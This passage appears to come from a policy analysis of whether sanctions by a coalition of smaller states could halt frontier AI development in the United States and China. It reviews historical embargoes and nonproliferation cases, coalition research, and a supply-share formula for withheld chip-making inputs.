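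Hufbauer and colleagues count the Suez crisis as the only time one major power has stopped another's military adventure through sanctions alone, despite Pape's objection about Soviet nuclear threats. Britain needed the money immediately and had nobody else to ask. It also had much less to lose by obeying than Japan did in 1941, since it could abandon a recent and unpopular operation and still keep its alliance with the United States and its own defences.

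### The Arab oil embargo

The Arab embargo of 1973–74 is the nearest precedent for sanctions by smaller states on a great power. The embargoing states' combined GNP was about 4% of America's, but they sold oil, which industrial countries could not quickly do without.

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the United States began flying weapons to Israel. Arab producers started cutting their oil output on 17 October. Two days later several of them stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands because both countries supported Israel, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The oil weapon*. They extended the ban to Portugal and South Africa, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The United States and the Oil Embargo*.

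Licklider (1988) explains in *The Power of Oil* that most of the Arab producers also cut their total exports because an embargoed country could otherwise have bought Arab oil from somebody else. They planned a further cut of 5% every month until their demands were met. The price of oil quadrupled over the same period, largely because of OPEC, the wider group of oil exporters. OPEC's non-Arab members, such as Iran and Venezuela, did not join the embargo.

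The producers wanted Israel to return the territory it had captured in 1967, grant the Palestinians their "legitimate rights", and accept a change in the status of Jerusalem. Only the United States had much influence over Israel, and the producers hoped to make American policy more even-handed. They asked less of Western Europe and Japan. Public statements of support would do much to satisfy them, and Licklider considers the issue quite unimportant to those governments.

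The targets looked vulnerable. American oil production had peaked in 1970, leaving the country increasingly dependent on imports (Painter, 2014). Western Europe got three quarters of its oil from the Middle East, and Japan was even more dependent, according to an article from the time reprinted in the New Statesman (2025). Importing countries used too much oil to stockpile it easily, and many producers could afford to stop exporting for a while.

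The embargo deprived its targets of very little because traders sent Arab oil to countries that could still buy it and oil from elsewhere to those that couldn't. Resources for the Future's *Forty Years Later an Oil Crisis Retrospective* concludes that this rerouting spared the targets any major disruption and made the embargo a "token gesture". It attributes the price spike partly to rising American demand and stockpiling by nervous governments and companies, and says that US price controls worsened the shortage by holding back new American production. Some specialised chip-making machines have only one maker, so a coalition that withheld them might not see its targets switch to other suppliers as oil buyers did.

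Even so, several governments changed what they said. The Dutch had backed Israel more openly than any other member of the European Community. When the embargo began, the other members refused a Dutch request to share oil. Instead, on 6 November, the Community's governments, including the Dutch, issued a declaration. In it they called on Israel to end "the territorial occupation" that had begun in 1967, and said that a peace settlement should take the Palestinians' legitimate rights into account.

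Signing the declaration looked like surrender to the Dutch public and the US government, but according to Licklider, it was hard to tell how much Dutch policy had changed. The declaration left open whether Israel had to leave all of the territory or only part, and the Dutch foreign minister had recommended almost the same policy the year before. The Dutch gained little by signing, because the producers cancelled December's cut for the other European countries but kept the Netherlands under embargo.

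Japan went further on 22 November, when its government called on Israel to withdraw from all the territory it had occupied in 1967 and warned that it might reconsider its relations with Israel. A month later the producers exempted Japan from the cuts.

The United States kept arming Israel but put more effort into diplomacy, negotiating with the oil producers and, at the same time, with Israel, Egypt and Syria. On 18 January 1974 Israel and Egypt agreed to separate their forces, and Israel began a limited withdrawal in the Sinai. The producers were already asking for less. In December they had offered to end the embargo in return for a gradual Israeli withdrawal, and in January they raised production by 10% instead of cutting it by another 5%, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The 1973 oil embargo*. They lifted the embargo on the United States on 18 March and on the Netherlands on 11 July,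 although Israel still held most of the land it had captured in 1967.

Scholars disagree about whether the Arab oil embargo succeeded. Hufbauer and colleagues count it as a narrow success, scoring it 3 for its result and 3 for its contribution to that result. Licklider studied the policies of the United States, the Netherlands, Britain, Canada and Japan from 1967 to 1982 and found that the embargo had not significantly changed any of them. He thought it put too little political pressure on the leaders who made the decisions. Others thought the Arab states had won. Klaus Knorr, whom Licklider cites, listed the oil crisis as one of only four examples of successful economic coercion, though he too was sceptical about the effect of the embargo itself.

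Assessments of the embargo differ partly over what counts as a concession. Japan's statement of November 1973 was a real change of position if words count as policy, but close to nothing if only pressure on Israel counts. The embargo's effects are also hard to separate from those of other events. The United States had its own reasons to prevent another war, and the rise in oil prices made the Arab producers rich. A review of Licklider's book *Political Power and the Arab Oil Weapon* argues that the industrial countries did eventually change their behaviour, but because they wanted Arab customers, not because they feared another shortage. Graf (2012), in *Making Use of the "Oil Weapon"*, objects to scoring the embargo as a success or a failure. He argues that both sides kept trying to redefine what the measures were and what they were for, so a simple model of sender and target obscures what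 happened.

Hufbauer and colleagues record the Arab oil embargo as a net gain for the countries that imposed it, because they sold less oil at a much higher price. In a chip coalition, by contrast, companies that stopped selling chip-making equipment to their largest customers would probably lose money from the first day.

The oil producers' losses came later. *The Oil Weapon*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, argues that importers who fear for their supplies will invest in efficiency and other fuels even at high cost, which eventually reduces the exporters' income. It also argues that an oil embargo inevitably harms friendly countries. *Crude Realities* describes how European governments responded to the 1973 embargo by pursuing their own deals with oil producers, while the United States tried to organise the consuming countries at an energy conference in February 1974.

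### The Soviet Union and Russia

In January 1980 President Jimmy Carter stopped most sales of American grain to the Soviet Union, which had just invaded Afghanistan. He also led a boycott of that summer's Moscow Olympics. The Soviet Union bought grain elsewhere, including from Argentina, and Hufbauer and colleagues put its loss at only 0.04% of GNP. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. American farmers objected so strongly that Congress passed a law in 1985 under which an embargo covering only farm goods ends after 60 days unless Congress votes to extend it.

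The next attempt hurt the Western alliance more than it hurt the Soviet Union. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Ronald Reagan banned sales of turbines and pipe-laying equipment for a pipeline that would bring Soviet gas to Western Europe. In 1982 he extended the ban to European companies that used American technology. European governments refused to cooperate and, according to Hufbauer and colleagues, wondered whether the sanctions were aimed at Moscow or at their own firms. The United States withdrew the measures within the year, and the Soviet Union finished the pipeline.

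Western governments imposed sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea in 2014, including limits on its companies' access to foreign credit. Iacoviello cites research showing that Russian companies outside the sanctions shrank more than the sanctioned ones, because the limits made credit scarce at home. Russia kept Crimea, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine.

The sanctions that followed were much broader, but the countries imposing them again hesitated over energy. The G7 group of rich democracies capped the price of Russian oil instead of trying to keep it off the market, because a shortage would have hurt them too. China and India bought much of the oil that Europe stopped buying. Russia's economy shrank slightly in 2022 but grew in the next two years, and its army was still fighting in Ukraine at the end of 2025.

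Iacoviello compares the sanctions on Russia with the League of Nations' failed sanctions on Italy in 1935. In both cases, he argues, the countries imposing sanctions escalated gradually and enforced them weakly, which gave the target time to adapt. The sanctions on Russia did not persuade its government to stop the war, but they may have weakened its war effort, since it would have had more to fight with if it had kept full access to Western money and parts.

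### What the successes have in common

Every clear success against a large state came quickly. Britain gave way within weeks, and none of the six successes by smaller senders took more than about two years. Hufbauer and colleagues did not rate the two sides as adversaries beforehand in any of these successes, whereas the Soviet Union and Japan in 1941 were both adversaries of the United States. This fits the wider finding that sanctions work better between friendly states.

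In most of the successes, the sender also controlled something that the target needed and could not soon get elsewhere, such as dollars for Britain. The main exceptions are the disputes with France and Italy in the 1990s, in which the sender's demands were modest. The United States had this kind of control over Japan and still failed. Japan's leaders thought that obeying would end their country's future as a great power, whereas Britain could leave Egypt and remain much the same country. If the American and Chinese governments see frontier AI as essential to their future as great powers, an embargo on a vital part could make them look for a way to seize or replace it before they considered giving in.

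Iacoviello adds that a target has no reason to comply unless it believes the sender will then lift the sanctions. This was simple at Suez because anyone could see whether the troops had left. A halt to frontier AI has no such end point, since the United States and China would have to keep complying for years. The coalition would have to restore trade while remaining able to cut it off again. Restored trade would also let both countries stockpile whatever the coalition had withheld.

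## Does a larger coalition do better?

Larger coalitions usually do more economic harm to their targets, but for most of the twentieth century they were not clearly more successful. Coalitions tended to break up before the target gave in, unless an international institution held them together. The number of members is also a poor guide to how much a coalition can hurt a particular industry, because two countries that make nearly all of a vital part can do more damage by withholding it than thirty countries that make half of it.

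### Why allies did not seem to help

Hufbauer and colleagues rate how much help the main sender got from other countries, from 1 (none) to 4 (significant). The average is 2.1 for both successful and failed sanctions. In the previous edition of their study, more help was associated with less success. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, found at least four studies that also associated more cooperation with less success, and none that showed a significant benefit from cooperation.

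One possible reason is that senders seek allies mainly when they want something difficult. A large country can often win a small concession alone, so the cases without allies would include many easy ones. The scores give this some support. When the demand was modest, successful senders had less help than unsuccessful ones (1.5 against 1.9). When the aim was to impair a target's military potential, the goal most like halting frontier AI, successful senders had more help (2.9 against 2.4). That is encouraging for a coalition, but it rests on only nine successes, some of them won by wartime allies.

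Drezner doubted that hard goals were the explanation. If they were, coalitions should form more often in disputes over territory or between hostile states, and he found no significant sign of either. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), a study of why states join each other's sanctions, had also found that ambitious demands did not attract more cooperation.

Coalitions may also do badly because their members have to agree on what to demand. Hufbauer and colleagues note that members often lose time negotiating and weaken their sanctions to keep reluctant partners in the coalition. Anne Miers and Clifton Morgan argued in 2002 that the number of issues matters most. If members disagree about one issue, such as how large an AI training run to allow, they can usually settle on a middle position. With several issues, there is nearly always another package that many members would prefer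 to the current demand, and the target can offer it to split the coalition.

A coalition against frontier AI could easily split if it made more than one demand. Suppose it demanded both a halt and guaranteed access to existing American models. The United States could offer only the access, and members that had joined mainly because they feared dependence might accept. Miers and Morgan thought that an international institution could prevent such splits by making it harder for members to change the agreed demand.

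Drezner's own explanation was that members break their promises. Eight days after the American grain embargo of 1980 began, the other main exporters (Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community) promised not to exploit it. A few days later the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and Canada then began to sell more too. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year.

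Drezner tested this explanation on 110 cases from the 1990 edition of the list by Hufbauer's team. The average cost to the target was 1% of its national product when the main sender had no help and 3.6% when it had significant help, so smuggling had not cancelled out the effect of extra members. But when the economic harm was the same, senders with more allies won smaller concessions, unless an international institution backed the sanctions. Drezner concluded that targets were waiting for the coalition to fall apart.

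When an institution backed the sanctions, more cooperation was associated with larger concessions. This result is less certain because only 24 cases had such backing. Drezner estimates that even a close coalition with an institution's backing does only somewhat better than a lone sender that inflicts the same harm, and that most of the coalition's advantage comes from inflicting more harm.

### What newer data show

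Using the larger TIES dataset, Bapat and Morgan (2009) found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. As Miers and Morgan had predicted, the advantage depended on how many issues were in dispute and whether an international institution took part.

Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, then tested how far such findings depend on the choice of statistical model. Using data on 842 threatened or imposed sanctions from 1971 to 2000, they ran a regression for each of the 262,143 possible combinations of 18 factors that scholars had linked to success. Two factors were consistently associated with success, both for threats and for sanctions that took effect: the involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target. Having more than one sender had no consistent effect.

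The two TIES studies can be reconciled if allies help mainly by raising the cost to the target and by bringing in an institution, because the number of allies should then stop mattering once a model accounts for both. The result for institutions may still overstate their influence, since governments probably find it easier to get institutional backing for causes that already have wide support. Early and Cilizoglu (2020), in *Economic Sanctions in Flux*, also warn that most of what scholars know about sanctions comes from twentieth-century cases, before governments relied so heavily on financial measures and on penalties against individuals and companies.

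An anti-AI coalition could not use the most obvious institution, the United Nations Security Council, because the United States and China can each veto sanctions there. When Hufbauer and colleagues tested whether institutions help, they counted only bodies to which both the sender and the target belonged, so a treaty organisation without the United States and China would not qualify.

The organisation that Amadori and his co-authors propose could still do some of the things Drezner says institutions do. It could tell each member whether the others were complying, compensate the members that suffered most, and give governments an excuse to resist their own exporters. But Drezner also thinks that states keep their word partly because breaking it would damage an institution they value for other reasons. A new treaty body would have no such value at first, but the European Union already does,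 so it could hold its members together better than an improvised alliance could.

### How much harm allies add

Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues (2023), in *Brothers in Arms*, estimated how much a coalition changes the economic harm from sanctions, using the 2012 sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme and the 2014 sanctions on Russia. They used trade records to work out how much the sanctions had raised the cost of trade in each sector, then entered these increases into a model of the world economy with 141 countries and regions. In the model, buyers get each product from whichever country can deliver it most cheaply. When sanctions make one route more expensive, buyers and sellers look for others, and wages and prices adjust everywhere.

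The team could then change which countries imposed sanctions and recalculate the result. The table shows the target's welfare loss, which is roughly the fall in what its income can buy.

| Target and senders | Sanctions as imposed | Full embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, actual coalition | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Iran, every country | 4.9% | 13.2% |
| Russia, actual coalition | 1.4% | 8.8% |
| Russia, every country | 2.5% | 15.2% |

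On average, a country did 20% more harm to Iran, and 12% more to Russia, as the last member to join the coalition than it would have done alone. If Germany alone refuses Russian goods, Russia can sell them elsewhere, but it has fewer other buyers if Germany's neighbours already refuse them too.

Joint action did not always make sanctions cheaper for the senders. The average coalition member lost about 4.5% less from sanctioning Russia jointly than it would have by acting alone, partly because Russian prices fell and partly because domestic producers gained business. It lost about 15% more from sanctioning Iran jointly, because the members banned Iranian oil and then had to compete with one another for other supplies, although Norway, a member that exports oil, benefited.

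The losses were also uneven. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia gave up a relatively large share of their income to sanction Russia but added little to its losses. To equalise the burden, members would have had to pay one another $2.9 billion for the Iran sanctions and $4.9 billion for the Russia sanctions. The United States would have contributed the most, about $4.4 billion in total, so a coalition against it would have to find another large contributor.

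Which countries joined mattered much more than how many. China was the most valuable absent member of the coalitions against both Iran and Russia. If it had joined, Iran's loss would have been 75% larger and Russia's 22% larger, while China would have lost only about 0.03% of its welfare. The next most useful additions would have been India, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa against Iran, and Vietnam and Belarus against Russia. Chowdhry and colleagues also built a hypothetical coalition one country at a time, always adding the country that did the most damage to the target for each dollar it lost itself. Ten countries, including China and Russia, were enough to harm Iran as much as the entire actual coalition did.

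These results depend on the model. Mahlstein and colleagues used a different one and found that Chinese participation would add very little to Russia's loss and cost China and its partners much more. Both models describe whole economies that have had time to adjust, not one industry deprived of a few inputs.

### Share of supply

For a single input, a standard formula shows why the share of supply matters more than the number of suppliers. Economists often treat different suppliers' versions of a good as imperfect substitutes. They use a number *k*, the elasticity of substitution, for how easily buyers switch between them. A high *k* suits wheat, which is much the same wherever it comes from, and a low *k* suits a specialised machine. The cost of the input to a buyer is then a price index:

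P = (Σ aᵢ pᵢ^(1−k))^(1/(1−k))

Here pᵢ is the price that supplier *i* charges, and aᵢ reflects how much buyers want that supplier's version. Each supplier contributes one term to the sum, and its share of the buyer's spending equals its share of the sum. If a coalition with a combined share *s* stops selling, a fraction 1−s of the sum is left. As long as *k* is greater than 1 and the remaining suppliers keep their prices the same, the index rises by a factor of

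(1−s)^(−1/(k−1))

The index is the cost of getting the same use out of the input as before, including the cost of making do with a worse version. The model in *Brothers in Arms* implies the same relationship. The table gives the factor for three values of *k*.

| Share withdrawn | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
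| 99% | 100 | 10 | 3.2 |

With *k* at 3, withdrawing half the supply of an input raises its cost by about 40%. Withdrawing 90% roughly triples the cost and withdrawing 99% raises it tenfold, so going from 90% to 99% adds more to the cost than withdrawing the first 90%. Thirty countries that together supply 60% of an input would raise its cost by a factor of 1.6, while two countries that supply 95% would raise it by a factor of 4.5. A coalition should therefore recruit the last important maker of a part before it recruits countries that make none, although those countries may still help by refusing to resell it.

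A coalition's leverage depends on how much of the target's total supply it provides, counting what the target makes at home. A coalition might have 80% of world exports of some chemical but supply only 40% of what American factories use. *International Power* (2025) measures a country's leverage in a similar way, by how much of the target's imports it supplies, with more weight on goods where buyers find it hard to switch.

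Maggiori, an economist at Stanford University, argues in an essay for the IMF (2026) that a medium-sized economy can withstand much of a dominant power's coercion if an alternative supplier has even 10% of the market. The dominant power loses most of its leverage as the alternative's share grows from 1% to 10%, and loses less with each further increase. He was writing about American power and a Chinese alternative, but the same reasoning applies to a coalition of smaller states. At a *k* of 3, the factor falls from 10 to 3.2 when an alternative grows from 1% to 10% of supply.

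Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, add that a powerful country's leverage comes from coordinating threats across separate economic relationships. A foreign company might manage if it lost one supplier, but not if it lost its bank too. In their framework, a target will concede no more than it would lose if the threat were carried out. One government can coordinate threats by itself, but smaller states would need a treaty to combine, for example, a threat to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines with a threat to withhold Japanese materials.

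The formula can understate the harm in the short run and overstate it over several years. It assumes that the remaining suppliers can meet any demand at their old prices, but a firm with 1% of a market for complex machines cannot make a hundred times as many next year, so buyers may be unable to get the machine at any price. Over several years, the same firm can expand and customers can redesign their factories, so the harm shrinks.

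A price rise alone might also achieve little. If an input accounts for 2% of the cost of a data centre, making it ten times as expensive adds 18% to the total. Companies that expect to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI would probably pay the extra. The coalition would have to create a physical shortage to slow them.

### Outside suppliers

The same formula shows why it is hard to keep outside suppliers out of the market. If a coalition withdraws 99% of an input and customers keep spending as much as before, a supplier that had the other 1% of the market could in principle sell a hundred times as much by value. Each country that joins the coalition therefore raises the reward for staying outside it. In simulations by Chowdhry and colleagues, when China joined the sanctions on Iran, the average gain of the countries still outside rose by about half.

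The political scientist Bryan Early calls countries that undermine sanctions in this way "sanctions busters". He discussed them in a 2014 debate at Cato Unbound and in his book *Busted Sanctions*, which distinguishes trade for profit from political aid. Traders in the United Arab Emirates grew rich by selling to Iran what American companies could not, although their government was friendly to the United States. The Soviet Union subsidised Cuba because it wanted the Cuban government to survive. A coalition against frontier AI would have to worry about both kinds of sanctions buster, and those that trade for profit may well be friendly to it.

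Hufbauer and colleagues found that sanctions lasted more than 13 years on average when another major power helped the target, and less than six when none did. Causation probably runs both ways, because help lets a target hold out and a long dispute gives other powers time to step in. Targets also received such help less often when sanctions succeeded, particularly when the sanctions were meant to stop a military adventure.

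An outsider is harder to stop if it can make the good itself than if it can only resell it. Argentina grew its own grain, so the United States could not stop it from supplying the Soviet Union. A country that buys a specialised machine from a coalition member can pass it on, but the member can refuse the next order or insist on checking where the machine ends up. If nobody outside the coalition makes an input, the coalition mainly has to check its customers, which is still difficult. According to one report that Drezner cites, more than a thousand lorries a week crossed from Macedonia into Serbia in the early 1990s despite United Nations sanctions.

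The proposed treaty would restrict trade with any state that did not join. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that trying to force reluctant countries to cooperate has seldom worked, and they recommend that countries imposing sanctions either act alone or design the sanctions with their allies.

### If the great powers supply each other

The most important suppliers outside the coalition might be the two targets themselves. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China, so an embargo by smaller states would cut off some of the substitutes China now relies on. But the United States could resume sales.

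Suppose, for illustration, that smaller states make 60% of some input, the United States 30% and China 10%, and that the United States refuses to sell to China. China then gets six sevenths of its supply from the smaller states. With *k* at 3, an embargo by those states would raise China's cost by a factor of 2.6. If the United States responded by selling to China again, the factor would be only 1.3. The United States depends less on its rival in this example, since its cost would rise by a factor of 1.6 if China kept selling to it and 1.8 if China did not.

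While the United States and China compete, each has a reason to limit the other's access to such inputs, so each might add to the coalition's pressure without sharing its aims. An embargo on both would weaken that reason, because each could offer the other things that neither could still buy from smaller states. Such a trade would be most attractive if it let both resume work that the coalition had stalled. It would not require a new treaty, since the US government could lift its export controls with the same kind of order that reversed its restriction on the H20 chip in 2025.

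## Have sanctions ever stopped a strategic weapons or technology programme?

American threats ended nuclear weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, and probably kept other governments from starting one. Sanctions have a much worse record against countries that depended little on the United States and had already started a programme. The first five states to build the bomb all kept it, and attempts to withhold materials or knowledge from four of them caused delay at most. Western export controls did not stop the Soviet Union's weapons programmes either, though they may have helped keep its computers years behind Western ones.

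### Threats before a programme begins

Nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, attributes much of this change to American law. From 1976, Congress passed a series of laws that required the US government to cut off aid to countries that took certain steps towards a bomb. A country considering such a step then had to expect a penalty, which would hurt more if it relied on the United States for trade, aid or protection.

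Nicholas Miller of Brown University tested whether the threat of American sanctions deters states from seeking nuclear weapons. He used a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, compiled a list of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He found that once the threat was credible, states that depended heavily on the United States became less likely to pursue a bomb. According to Miller, only Iran and Iraq began programmes after 1980, and neither had much American support to lose.

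The same threat rarely stopped countries that went ahead anyway. In Miller's later book, *Stopping the Bomb*, sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases in which a programme had already started. The rate is low partly because it leaves out countries that the threat deterred from starting. Matthew Fuhrmann, reviewing the book in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), compares relying on this rate to judging a speed limit by the number of tickets issued. By Miller's account, South Korea and Taiwan gave way because they had started before Congress passed its laws and did not expect a penalty.

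Dependence on the United States usually came with American protection, which gave a country less reason to want a bomb. That protection cannot be the whole explanation, because it was older than the laws. But other things also changed in the 1970s, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Miller found the same pattern after allowing for which countries had joined, but Fuhrmann points out that the treaty may have changed expectations everywhere, including among states outside it. Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer, doubts that the American threat was as consistent as Miller's argument requires. President Carter let nuclear fuel go to India despite a new law against it, and both he and President Reagan overlooked Pakistan's nuclear programme when they needed the country's help against Soviet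 forces in Afghanistan.

For the American and Chinese AI programmes, which are already under way, the relevant figure is the three successes in 22 cases.

### South Korea and Taiwan

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and a country can get plutonium by reprocessing spent reactor fuel. In late 1974 South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, authorised work on nuclear weapons technology, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. His government arranged to buy a small reprocessing plant from France.

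In November 1975 two senior American diplomats, Habib and Lord (1975), urged Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Korean Reprocessing* to press Park harder. They proposed warning him that buying the plant would cost South Korea $249 million in American credits for a nuclear power station. They thought Park was partly bluffing, but recognised that the United States had less leverage if he could buy reactors elsewhere.

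The United States therefore needed the other suppliers' help. Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea a reactor, also pressed Park's government. Lodal and Elliott's *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* reports that France had said it would not object to a cancellation if its company recovered the roughly $4 million it had already spent. Park dropped the French plant in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December. Kissinger agreed with the Canadian foreign minister that their governments had delivered a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

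South Korea was unusually exposed to economic pressure. Engelhardt (1996), in *Rewarding Nonproliferation*, notes that it sold 26% of its exports to the United States and owed about $20 billion abroad in the late 1970s, mostly to American and Japanese banks. But he thinks the alliance mattered more than money, because building a bomb would have taken four to six years. If American troops had left during that time, South Korea would have faced the North without a bomb or an ally.

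Park also got an assurance from President Ford that American troops and nuclear weapons would stay in South Korea. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) describes research showing that Park's government was willing to give up the programme in exchange for concessions and delayed its decision while it bargained. The outcome was a success for both sanctions and security promises.

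Taiwan took longer to stop. In 1976 it promised the United States that it would end all reprocessing work. According to *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007), American inspectors found suspicious activity in 1977 and signs of a secret enrichment programme in 1978. Each time, Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, made new commitments. He complained that the Americans were treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". In 1988 the deputy director of the main nuclear laboratory, whom the CIA had recruited, disappeared abroad. Americans then found a facility at the laboratory that broke Taiwan's earlier promises, and insisted that Taiwan dismantle it and shut down its research reactor.

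Even a state that relied on the United States for its survival kept suspect work going for more than a decade after first agreeing to stop. The Americans knew about it because they had inspectors and an agent inside the laboratory. A coalition of smaller states would need similar knowledge of American and Chinese data centres. It would also have no troops to withdraw, and several of its likely members rely on American troops themselves.

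### Countries with less to lose

| Country | Main pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | US threats to credits and the alliance in 1975–76, with Canadian and French help | Dropped the reprocessing plant and suspended the programme in 1976 |
| Taiwan | Repeated US demands and inspections, 1976–88 | Shut down its research reactor in 1988 |
| India | Canada ended nuclear cooperation after the 1974 test; US limits on nuclear trade; wider sanctions in 1998 | Tested again in 1998 and kept its weapons |
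| Pakistan | US aid cut-offs in the late 1970s and 1990; more sanctions in 1998 | Tested in 1998 and kept its weapons |
| North Korea | Decades of US sanctions; UN sanctions from 2006 | Froze plutonium production from 1994 to 2002, then tested in 2006 |
| Iran | US sanctions; UN sanctions from 2006; European oil embargo in 2012 | Accepted limits in 2015 and exceeded them after the US left the deal |

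In India's case, an early attempt came from a smaller state, Canada, which had supplied a research reactor. Its prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that Canada would reassess its nuclear cooperation if India used Canadian-supplied reactors to make an explosive. Gandhi dismissed the concern as "hypothetical", according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 test. Canada then cut off help, but it could not take back a reactor that was already running.

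Sanctions can fail when the country imposing them has a more important goal. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its nuclear programme in 1979, but after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, it gave Pakistan billions of dollars in new aid. By the time it stopped that aid in 1990, Pakistan could build a nuclear bomb.

The United States had almost nothing left to withhold from North Korea. In 1994 the Clinton administration proposed an arms embargo, to be followed by a ban on oil and on money sent from Japan. China and Japan, whose cooperation would have been essential, hesitated because they feared a desperate government might start a war. North Korea instead agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for oil and two new reactors. The freeze held for eight years, and the United States and its allies achieved it mostly by offering rewards.

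Iran is the most encouraging case for a coalition. Decades of American sanctions had not stopped its nuclear work. Once Europe stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled the oil trade, Iran's exports fell by about half, and in 2015 it agreed to strict limits and inspections. According to Miller, Iran had expected American sanctions but not such broad ones. However, the agreement allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium at a low level, so the sanctions limited the programme but did not end it. They also had the support of every major power, including Russia and China, which voted for the UN measures.

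The agreement failed after the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although Iran was complying. Iran expanded its enrichment, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that reversals like the 2018 withdrawal have made American promises of relief hard to believe. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but the sanctions stayed and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its own programme that year, and in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped overthrow its leader. A coalition would have to persuade the United States and China that nobody would exploit their restraint in this way.

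The United States may find its own record hard to repeat. Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that it is becoming less able to make and keep such bargains, and will have to offer more to get them. According to *Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (2025), the United States might now accept a South Korean nuclear bomb instead of threatening its ally as it did in the 1970s.

### Why nobody stopped the major powers

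The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. These cases are weak evidence that sanctions cannot stop a major power, because hardly anyone tried to coerce the four with sanctions. The United States tolerated the British bomb and at times considered letting other allies have one. It tried to talk France out of its weapons, but the laws that made American threats credible came more than a decade later. China and the Soviet Union already faced Western embargoes, so they had little Western trade left to lose.

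Other governments did try to withhold what the programmes needed. During the Second World War, the United States and Britain began buying up the world's high-grade uranium ore, most of it from the Belgian Congo. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. The Soviet Union built one in four years, with the help of spies and lower-grade ore from Central Asia and Eastern Europe. In 1946 Congress ended nearly all atomic cooperation with Britain, which then built a bomb by itself.

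China's case is more striking because China had depended almost entirely on one supplier, the Soviet Union. The Soviets had helped it build enrichment plants and train scientists, but they refused in 1959 to deliver a promised sample bomb and withdrew their experts in 1960. China still tested a bomb in 1964.

In the mid-1960s the US government refused to license the sale of advanced American computers to the French atomic energy commission, which wanted them for work on a hydrogen bomb. France still tested one in 1968. By then its government had also launched the Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry.

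These failures show that a determined major power can often work around a missing input, but they are weaker evidence about coercion. The United States now relies on smaller states for some chip-making equipment far more than the Soviet Union relied on any other country in 1949. On the successful cases, Andrew Coe, a reviewer in Saunders and colleagues, argues that the United States could stop the bomb from spreading only because the Soviet Union cooperated. Both superpowers stood to lose influence if their allies acquired bombs, so each restrained its own allies. Under the sanctions plan, smaller states would instead have to police the two strongest powers without a great power's support.

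### Coercion and denial

The cases above involve two kinds of pressure. Coercion tries to change the decision of the target's leaders by threatening something they value, such as an alliance. Denial withholds what a programme needs, so it can delay the programme even if the leaders never change their minds. Trade sanctions and export controls differ in a similar way. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, trade sanctions aim to change the behaviour of one target, whereas export controls traditionally apply to every buyer of a sensitive good.

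Governments mostly withhold sensitive goods through supplier groups, in which the countries that make those goods agree on a list of exports to control. Seven countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1975, after India's nuclear test. Later groups cover chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and conventional arms. Each government still decides which export licences to grant. The groups work by consensus, which has let Russia block additions to the lists of three groups it belongs to. In response, governments have adopted some of the blocked controls separately, including controls on quantum computers and semiconductor technology.

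The nuclear group was weak at first because its members wanted to sell. Lodal and Elliott of the US National Security Council expected French and West German opposition to leave its rules much looser than what the United States was demanding of South Korea. Sarkar adds that many of the goods were hard to control because they had civilian uses. Pakistan's centrifuge programme took advantage of this. The engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan copied designs while working for a Dutch contractor, and his network then bought parts from European companies. North Korea avoided some suppliers by choosing a reactor that needed neither enriched uranium nor heavy water, both of which it would have had to import.

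Estimates of the resulting delays are rough. Where Hufbauer's team credits denial with adding years to a programme, poor management or a lack of money may also have contributed. The physicist R. Scott Kemp is more sceptical and has argued that export controls cannot stop a competent state from enriching uranium, because small teams with fairly ordinary workshops can build simple centrifuges.

India's cryogenic rocket engine gives a clearer measure of the delay. In 1993 the United States persuaded Russia not to give India the technology for this type of engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and lifts heavy satellites. The missile suppliers' group treated such technology as sensitive. India began developing its own engine and first flew one successfully in 2014, two decades later, after which it no longer needed a supplier. The two-decade delay overstates the effect of the denial, because Russia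 still sold India a few finished engines, which made developing its own less urgent.

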